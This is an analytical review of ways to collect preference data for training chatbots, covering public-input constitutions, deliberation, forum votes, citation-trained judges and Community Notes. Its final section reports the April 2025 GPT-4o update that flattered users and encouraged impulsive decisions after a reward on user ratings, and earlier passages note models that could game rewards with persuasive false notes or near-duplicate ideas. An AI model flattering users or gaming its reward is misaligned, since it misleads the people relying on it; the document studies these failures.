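The DeepMind statements were about politics, and nobody used them to train a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot trained on public input. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, and asked them to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot.

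The researchers used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements from other participants. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, irrelevant or too unclear to use, which left 275.

Polis sorted the participants into two groups, of 708 and 386 people, according to how they had voted. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

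consensus score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

If 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it scores 0.45. If 70% of each group agree with another statement, it scores 0.49. The second statement ranks higher, although only 70% of all participants support it, compared with about 76% for the first. X's Community Notes also looks for support from people who usually disagree.

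The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic used for its Claude models. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to a labelling model, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then used Anthropic's constitutional method to train two models in the same way, except that one used the public constitution and the other used Anthropic's.

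About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public version emphasized impartiality and serving people with disabilities more. It also more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The two models performed almost identically on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes.

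Huang and colleagues also write that people rated Anthropic's version slightly higher on harmlessness. The gap was 22 Elo points, a win rate of about 53%, and was barely significant. However, the results table labels the same score "harmfulness", which would reverse the finding.

On political survey questions, the public model matched the opinions of every US political group less well, by two to three percentage points. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. Participants may have wanted this when they asked for impartiality, so a model that follows the public's rules may give survey answers that match the public's less closely.

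The study shows that a developer can train a model on rules chosen by the public without an obvious loss of ability, but the researchers had no direct measure of whether the model follows those rules. They also did not specify what the model should do when two principles conflict.

### Public views on OpenAI's rules

OpenAI used public input to revise the Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants also wrote and scored criteria for a good answer.

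A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with it about 80% of the time and disagreed mainly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The agreement rate depends partly on how the model interpreted the Model Spec. OpenAI notes that the model had already learned from human preference data, which could have made its rankings more like the participants'.

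The researchers used the disagreements to propose changes to the document in two ways. In one, a reasoning model suggested a change and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

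OpenAI changed the rules as a result of this exercise, but it reports no test of whether the changes affected a model's behaviour. It also did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

OpenAI also acknowledges that the study captured individual preferences on particular prompts, not wider effects on society. For example, a participant might like a persuasive political message without considering what would happen if a chatbot sent tailored versions to millions of voters. Participants never discussed the answers together, so collective alignment, despite its name, mostly collected private judgements from a wider range of people. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in the method.

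### What agreement costs

A round with the Habermas Machine takes about 15 minutes, so a group of five spends a combined 75 minutes on one question. At $20 an hour, that costs $25 in pay, while a five-minute comparison costs $1.67. Discussing each of the 100,000 pairs in the earlier budget for general comparisons would cost $2.5 million in pay alone.

Using groups to label individual pairs would therefore make little sense. If a group agrees on rules instead, as in *Collective Constitutional AI*, a language model can use them to label the pairs, and the cost of the group's time stays the same however many labels the developer needs. Bakker and colleagues reported a total cost of about £46,000 for their study, with participants earning an average of £15 an hour.

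A fuller discussion costs more. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes deliberative polls in six middle-income countries. Over two days, participants discussed policies in small groups and questioned experts, with briefing materials that set out arguments on each side. This took about ten hours. Paying 1,000 people $20 an hour for that time would cost $200,000, slightly more than paying annotators for 100,000 general comparisons.

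The Habermas Machine produces a statement in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes, but this saves only the mediator's time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

Simulating the participants would be cheaper, but the evidence that it works is poor. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that simulated groups agreed more than the human groups did. In a small additional study, 20 people discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring, and the discussion closed most of the gap between those who had experience of job-hunting and those who did not. Simulations based on the same people's earlier answers reproduced at most about a third of that change. A developer would therefore not know in advance whether a simulation was overstating or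 understating agreement.

### Who takes part and who writes the options

A group of five can agree on something that most people would reject. If 60% of the public support a policy, about 32% of groups of five chosen at random will have a majority against it. A developer therefore needs many groups and a way to combine their conclusions.

In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, producing a statement of common ground at each table, and then combining the statements in two further stages. They have not tested this. A view held by one person in ten would typically have a single supporter at each table, so it could disappear at the first stage even though 100 people held it.

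Recruitment also affects the result. *Collective Constitutional AI* excluded people who had never heard of generative AI because such people had given confused answers in pilot tests. It also could not balance its sample by race. OpenAI's participants had to read English. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, some groups are much less willing to accept AI mediation. If those groups don't take part, even a fair procedure will miss their views.

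*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that *Collective Constitutional AI* still involves a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a separate group. Suppose 100 members of the larger group rejected a principle that everyone else supported. The principle would score 608/708, or 0.86, which is above the 0.72 needed for inclusion.

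The people who write the options also influence the result. Huang and colleagues started the voting with 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. They think these statements made little difference because only the first voters were especially likely to see them. But they also removed proposals that their training method could not carry out, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity. OpenAI chose both the prompts and the answers that its participants judged.

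When a language model writes the statements, small changes to its instructions can greatly change what it writes. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) describes a system that prompts the model to express "a single, clear stance" and to avoid "listing multiple viewpoints". A prompt for a balanced summary would presumably produce quite different statements from the same opinions.

Tessler and colleagues checked whether their system had steered the 200 people in the representative sample. Groups whose statements leaned towards one side did not move significantly more towards that side, but the estimated effect was positive and too uncertain to rule out a modest influence. Participants could at least criticise a draft and see a new version, which OpenAI's participants could not do.

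People might also try to manipulate the process. If the system averages predicted ratings, someone can gain influence by overstating how much they dislike an option. Rankings, which the Habermas Machine uses, reduce that advantage, but a participant can still misrepresent their opinion to get a more favourable draft. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues call for research on this and say it is unknown whether people would take part in good faith with real political stakes.

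### When agreement hides a disagreement

Some critics doubt that agreement should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself did not want deliberation designed to produce consensus. The Habermas Machine's developers reply that a group statement can include members' remaining disagreements, and that people may accept it as the result of a fair process without sharing every view in it. An answer that includes disagreements could suit a chatbot, but it does not settle whether the chatbot should help with a dangerous request.

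Another worry is that people agree on a statement because it is vague. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested this by measuring how much people would disagree about what a statement means in practice. They take a policy and a set of specific cases, and ask several raters whether the policy permits each case. If x is the average share of "yes" judgements on a case, the score for that case is

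disagreement = 4x(1 − x)

The score is 0 when everyone gives the same clear answer and 1 when the answers split evenly. If 90% say the policy permits the case, the score is 0.36. A policy's ambiguity is its average score over all the cases.

The researchers applied the measure to statements from four Polis discussions, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. They looked for statements that both main opinion groups supported. Vaguer statements did not have broader support in any of the four.

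Another analysis covered Habermas Machine statements from groups that had disagreed at the start. As the statements became vaguer, fewer people strongly agreed, while more agreed slightly or were neutral. The share who disagreed changed little. In these discussions, vagueness seems to have weakened supporters' enthusiasm without winning over opponents.

This evidence against the objection is useful but indirect. Language models wrote the cases and simulated the raters. Dong and colleagues compared their scores with real people's in only one area, university policies on speech, and found a moderate correlation of 0.48. They did not control for statement length, and the data cannot show that vagueness caused the difference in support.

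The groups in the Habermas Machine experiments were also small. Tessler and colleagues warn in their 2026 essay that trying to please a much larger group could produce short, bland statements.

Even a rule that people strongly support can be interpreted in different ways. Dong and colleagues cite work by Clifford and others in which different interpreters of the same written constitution agreed only 73% of the time. Almost everyone may want a chatbot to choose the most respectful response, but the labelling model still has to judge which of two responses is more respectful.

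## Votes and citations as training data

People vote forum answers up or down, cite some papers and ignore others, and rate the notes that volunteers attach to misleading posts, all without a developer asking them to. These judgments of other people's writing cost a developer almost nothing to collect, and one score can combine the reactions of hundreds of people. Tong and colleagues see such community signals as the remedy for RLHF's supposed inability to reflect a community's preferences.

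Most projects that use votes or citations still train on pairs. A program finds two items that the same group could have seen in similar circumstances and labels the one with more votes or citations as better. The resulting record looks much like one from a paid annotator.

### Forum votes

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues at Anthropic prepared a reward model for human comparisons by first training it on millions of pairs. They built these pairs from Reddit comments, answers on Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites) and Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism. They then trained the model on a much smaller set of labels for the target task, such as Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of summaries.

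With 500 labelled pairs for a task, the extra training clearly improved accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped large models, but less.

Training on forum rankings also worked better when Askell and colleagues discarded part of the ranking. They attached a "good" or "bad" tag to each answer, then trained the model to score the better answer higher with the "good" tag and the worse answer higher with the "bad" tag. Compared with training the model to score one answer above the other, this raised accuracy on the final tasks by an average of about five points with 500 labelled pairs and two points with 5,000. They suggest that a model trained on a forum's exact order has to unlearn it when the next task ranks things differently.

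The Stanford Human Preferences dataset later applied the idea to Reddit alone, with about 385,000 pairs of comments. A comment counts as preferred only if it has a higher score than the other and was posted no earlier, because earlier comments have more time to collect votes.

The largest project of this kind is *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team took questions from three forums, picked two answers to each at random, and labelled the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as better. To choose a forum, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each and tested how often it picked the better of two answers from other sources.

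| Source of votes | Choices by Chatbot Arena visitors | Questions with a right answer | RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% |

Stack Exchange beat the other two forums on every test. Votes from its mathematics board alone predicted the choices of Chatbot Arena's visitors about as well as votes from the whole network. But no source predicted those choices with even 63% accuracy, and Reddit votes reached only 55%, where guessing would get 50%.

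The team then built about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, more than ten times as many as Meta collected for Llama 2. Paid labels for these pairs would have cost about $43 million at $2.88 each, the earlier budget's price for a general comparison. The team trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and used each pair once.

With more votes to train on, models of every size got steadily better at rejecting well-written answers that contained planted errors or missed the point. On questions with a right answer, such as mathematics and coding problems, the larger models kept improving on more of the tests, while the smaller ones improved little or not at all. Models did not improve consistently on subjective tests, which record the preferences of a limited number of people or AI judges.

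Votes helped most on tests where an answer could be right or wrong, and least on tests of preference alone. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker results on subjective tests to style. As their models saw more data, length and formatting affected the scores less, but some of the subjective tests favour longer or richer answers. It may also be that Stack Exchange's voters and the people behind the tests like different things, in which case more votes would only measure the voters' preferences more precisely. Both explanations cast doubt on the idea that community signals capture shared preferences better than annotators do.

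Forum votes were more useful as a first stage of training. Wang's team trained the resulting models further on three sets of human comparisons, with 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples. On many tests, they scored more than 5% higher than models that had skipped the forum data, and on some the gain exceeded 10% when human labels were scarce. As Anthropic also found in 2021, training on votes first reduced the number of human comparisons needed but did not replace them.

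### Citations as labels

Tong and colleagues apply the same approach to scientific papers and call it reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). They train a judge to predict which of two papers has more citations, then use it to train a second model that proposes research ideas.

The pairs came from 2.1 million preprints from before 2025. Both papers in a pair had to come from the same narrow field and about the same time, because older papers and papers in busy fields collect more citations. Their citation counts had to differ by at least eight and by at least 30% of the larger count. A pair with 20 and 12 citations qualifies, but a pair with 100 and 75 does not, because the difference is only 25% of the larger count. A pair with 10 and 3 is also excluded, because the difference is only seven citations.

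This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics. The label records only which paper had more citations, so a pair with 4,000 and 20 citations is labeled the same way as a pair with 40 and 20.

The judge is a language model that gives a choice instead of a score. It reads the two titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out its reasoning, and names the paper it expects to have more citations. For each pair, the training program draws eight such answers, gives a reward of 1 to each correct one and 0 to each wrong one, and measures every answer against the group:

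advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If six of the eight answers are correct, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the pair. Researchers call this method group relative policy optimisation.

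The best judge started from Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at a conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The 2025 papers came out after the training papers, and the biology preprints came from a field and a website that the training data did not cover. A version trained only on computer science papers also improved in other fields, and its score on the main test rose from 69.7% to 76.4%.

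A judge could do well just by learning that certain laboratories or fashionable topics attract citations. To check this, the team tested it on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same quarter and narrow field, and on another 245 pairs with more closely matched topics. Two versions of the judge, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, improved by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these tests. These shortcuts therefore cannot explain most of the improvement, although two papers by one scientist can still have different co-authors or get different amounts of publicity.

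### What the accuracy figures leave open

GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model without this training, scored 81.6% on the main test. The judge's 1.1-point lead is a difference of 11 pairs out of 1,000, well within the margin of error, and GPT-5.4 Thinking was ahead on computer science, 87.5% to 83.5%. Still, the judge is an open model that started about 12 points behind and caught up.

The scoring rule makes the effect of training harder to interpret. Tong and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and counted a prediction as correct only if the model picked the right paper both times. A model that guessed at random would score 25%, and one that always picked the first paper would score 0%. The smallest model they tested scored 5.3% before training and 61.9% afterwards, so much of its improvement must have come from picking the same paper in both orders. Some of Qwen3-30B's improvement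 may have the same cause. The published scores do not separate this consistency from a better understanding of the papers.

The test on reviewers' scores used easy comparisons. The team took submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and removed those with less confident reviewers and those on which reviewers disagreed most. From the rest, it kept only the top and bottom 10% by average score in each year. The median gap within a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The judge can evidently distinguish papers that reviewers agreed were strong from papers they agreed were weak. But the test excluded cases in which a community is divided, which are the ones that matter for the claim about community preferences.

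### A tournament for research ideas

The second model reads a paper's title and abstract and proposes a follow-up study. A citation count cannot serve as the reward, because nobody has written the study. Instead, the model proposes eight ideas for each paper and the judge compares every pair, which takes 28 comparisons. The reward for an idea is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

reward = wins against the other ideas / (number of ideas − 1)

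An idea that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 0.71. Because this reward is an average win rate, near-copies can distort it. An idea can get a higher reward by narrowly beating several weaker versions of itself.

Ideas from the trained 30-billion-parameter model beat those from its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When an untrained judge replaced the citation-trained one in the same tournament, the win rate was 73.0%. The untrained judge alone therefore accounts for 23 of the 31.5 points gained over an even 50%. The extra 8.5 points from citation data are barely outside the margin of error for 200 test papers. The evidence that citation data helps is stronger on 200 papers from later in 2025, where the win rate was 83.0% with the trained judge and 70.5% with the untrained one.

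Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro), and no scientists, judged these ideas. They voted on which of two ideas would have more citations, using the same prompt as the judge during training. Their majority vote was right on 84.4% of the published pairs, which Tong and colleagues give as a reason to trust it. But the papers in those pairs report finished work, while a model can invent an abstract with results that a real study would never produce. A high win rate may mean that the ideas are better, or that the model has learned to write abstracts that language models associate with citations. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation relies mainly on language models and that nobody has tried the ideas in practice.

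*Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) proposes learning from what online communities accept. Unlike Tong's experiment, it checks its language-model judges against human experts. Three experts from each of four communities compared responses to 50 prompts, and the researchers found that the models' judgements followed the experts'. The experts judged whether a response was relevant and sounded like the community, which is probably easier than judging whether a research idea is worth a year's work.

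### Whether citations capture more than individual preferences

None of these results tests the claim that RLHF cannot reflect a community "through individual preferences alone". A direct test would have experts compare the same papers individually, train one judge on their choices and another on citations, and see which better predicts what the community prefers. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices on data, training and evaluation include this comparison. The test would also need a separate measure of the community's preference, such as a survey, because scoring the judges by citations would favor the one trained on them.

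The new labels also differ less from the old ones than the claim suggests. They are still pairwise, and a developer could use them to train an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. Only their source has changed, and even that consists of individual decisions, since a citation count adds up choices made by separate groups of authors. This gives more weight to researchers who publish often. Researchers also cite papers that they criticise or whose data they need.

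Citations have an advantage over quick annotation because they draw on more information. An annotator who reads two abstracts has to guess which study will prove useful, while researchers who cite a paper a year later may have tried its method and know what has happened in the field since. Citations also come from more people, many of them specialists whom a developer could hardly afford to hire. These are good reasons to use citations for judging research, but they do not show that separate human choices cannot represent a group.

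### Researchers who want different things

A judge trained on citations gives every researcher the same answer. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (October 2026), Fan, Wang and colleagues tested how well a shared judgement fits individuals. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of research proposals for training and ten for testing. Two of the researchers disagreed on five of ten pairs.

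No single ranking can satisfy both people on those five pairs. The team had trained its shared model on language models' judgements of how earlier proposals turned out, and this model didn't predict both people's choices correctly on any of the five. After adjusting to each person's 15 comparisons, the system predicted both correctly on three. Its correct predictions rose from four to eight out of ten for one researcher and fell from seven to six out of ten for the other.

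Fan and colleagues present these two people as an illustration, so half is not an estimate of how often researchers disagree. Across the whole group, adjusting the shared model to each person raised its score only slightly, from 0.680 to 0.693, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to confident choices. Adjusting Tong's citation judge in the same way gave 0.644. The difference between the two sets of personal versions amounts to three or four of the 70 test choices. A shared judgement can therefore be a good guide on average and still fail completely on the pairs where two people disagree.

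For *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 research ideas. Reward models trained on each researcher's own ratings ordered pairs of new ideas correctly 77% of the time for one researcher and 80% for the other. Reward models trained on ratings from three language models were correct only 46% to 67% of the time.

Training on the other researcher's ratings gave about 75% for both, so the two had quite similar tastes, and the larger gap was between them and the language models. The setup may explain part of that gap, because the reward models trained on language models' ratings also received a literature review as input. But the result is a reason for caution about Tong's idea tournament, in which language models were the only judges.

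Gu and colleagues did ask the two researchers to judge the final output. Each compared 30 ideas from a small model trained on that researcher's taste with 30 from GPT-4.1, without knowing which was which. One preferred the small model's idea 19 times out of 30 and the other 17 times, or 60% overall. That difference could easily be due to chance.

### Rewarding agreement between opposed groups

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) also uses the name RLCF, but for a different method. Community Notes is a system on X, formerly Twitter, in which volunteers write notes to add context to misleading posts and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta has adopted a version of the system.

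To find such notes, the system fits this formula to the ratings:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The constant μ is the overall tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is the extra generosity of rater u. The terms fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on the same scale of viewpoints, so their product is high when both are on the same side. The remaining term, iₙ, is the part of a note's appeal that viewpoint does not explain, and the system uses it as the note's score.

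Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. Take μ as 0.4 and assume that everyone is equally generous, so iᵤ is 0.

| | Note P | Note Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating from the 80 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Rating from the 20 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Average rating | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Viewpoint of the note, fₙ | 0.45 | 0 |
| Score, iₙ | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Note P is more popular, but Q gets the higher score because both sides find it useful. If a developer built training pairs from the average ratings, as the forum projects do with votes, P would be the chosen answer.

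The formula needs a record of who rated what, because it estimates each rater's viewpoint from their ratings of many notes. Community Notes also counts against Tong's claim because, like the Habermas Machine, it builds a group judgement from individual ones.

Li and colleagues propose letting language models write notes while people still do all the rating. To train the language models, a reward model would predict how different types of user would rate a draft, and a program would calculate the expected iₙ from those predictions and use it as the reward. The team, which includes staff of X, presents this as a research proposal and reports no trained model.

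The team also lists ways the plan could go wrong. A model rewarded for seeming helpful may learn to write persuasive but false notes with convincing sources. It may also settle on a bland style that offends nobody, so the researchers suggest an extra reward for novel approaches. Too many machine-written notes could exhaust the volunteers who rate them, or discourage people from writing their own.

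Agreement between opposed groups is also different from accuracy. If a correction is true but one side refuses to accept it, iₙ will be low. Scoring by agreement may still be reasonable for a platform that wants both sides to trust its notes, but it would be a poor rule for a chatbot answering a question about vaccines.

### Early votes, self-selected voters and slow citations

Annotators usually judge alone, but voters on a forum can see how others have voted. Lev Muchnik, Sean Taylor and Sinan Aral measured how this affects voting in an experiment that MIT News described in August 2013. Over five months, they randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit. Comments with artificially raised ratings were 32% more likely than unaltered ones to get a favourable rating from the next person who saw them, and their average rating ended up 25% higher.

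Lowered ratings had no such lasting effect. They attracted some further negative votes, but more people voted to correct them. Raised ratings had an effect in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news. If other sites follow the same pattern, votes on technical questions may be more trustworthy than votes on political ones, where a developer would most like to know what a community thinks.

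Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, meaning that early ratings influence later ones. Suppose two equally good comments would each have ended with eight votes, but one gets a lucky early vote and ends with ten. If labels depend only on which comment has more votes, that comment will be labeled as better. Requiring a minimum gap helps. The difference of two votes is 20% of the larger count, so the 30% rule that Tong's team used for citations would exclude this pair. But 25% was the average increase, and some comments presumably gained much more.

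An answer posted in the first hour has an advantage even if voters don't copy each other, because more people will see it. The Stanford dataset's rule about posting times deals with this, but it discards every pair in which the earlier comment won. Matching papers by publication date deals with the same problem in citations.

Neither remedy changes who takes part. Forum voters choose to visit a site and vote, and no one checks whether they resemble the people who will use a chatbot. The differences between Reddit and Stack Exchange in the Qwen team's first experiment suggest how much the choice of forum matters, although the sites differ in content as well as in voters. The community in Tong's data consists of researchers who publish, mostly in physics. PRISM's researchers could match samples to a national census because they decided whom to recruit.

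Citations also take time to accumulate. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as all the citations it can ever be expected to receive, but they have to label pairs with the citations received so far. Suppose paper A gets 40 citations in its first year and five a year after that, while paper B gets five in its first year and 15 a year after that. A leads 40 to 5 after one year, but B leads 65 to 60 after five. Their test on papers from 2025 used citation counts from July 2026, when the oldest papers were about 18 months old. The judge's score of 83.1% therefore measures how well it predicts early citations. The team names delayed impact as a limitation and suggests modelling how citations grow over time.

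### User ratings and the flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

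The ratings were only part of the cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

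Flattery was probably more of a problem with these ratings than with forum votes, because the person who rates a ChatGPT answer is also the person it flatters. Most people who vote on a Stack Exchange answer did not ask the question, so they have no reason to enjoy praise directed at the person who did. Adding up millions of ChatGPT ratings doesn't remove the bias, because nearly everyone who gives one is rating an answer written to them.

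OpenAI's checks before the release had a similar weakness. The company gave the new model to a small number of users, whose ratings, preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. A test based on what users like cannot easily detect a model that has learned to please them too much. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the users' response.

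In an earlier note, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for flattery to its release process and committed to holding back a model over concerns about its behaviour, even when users' ratings are good.
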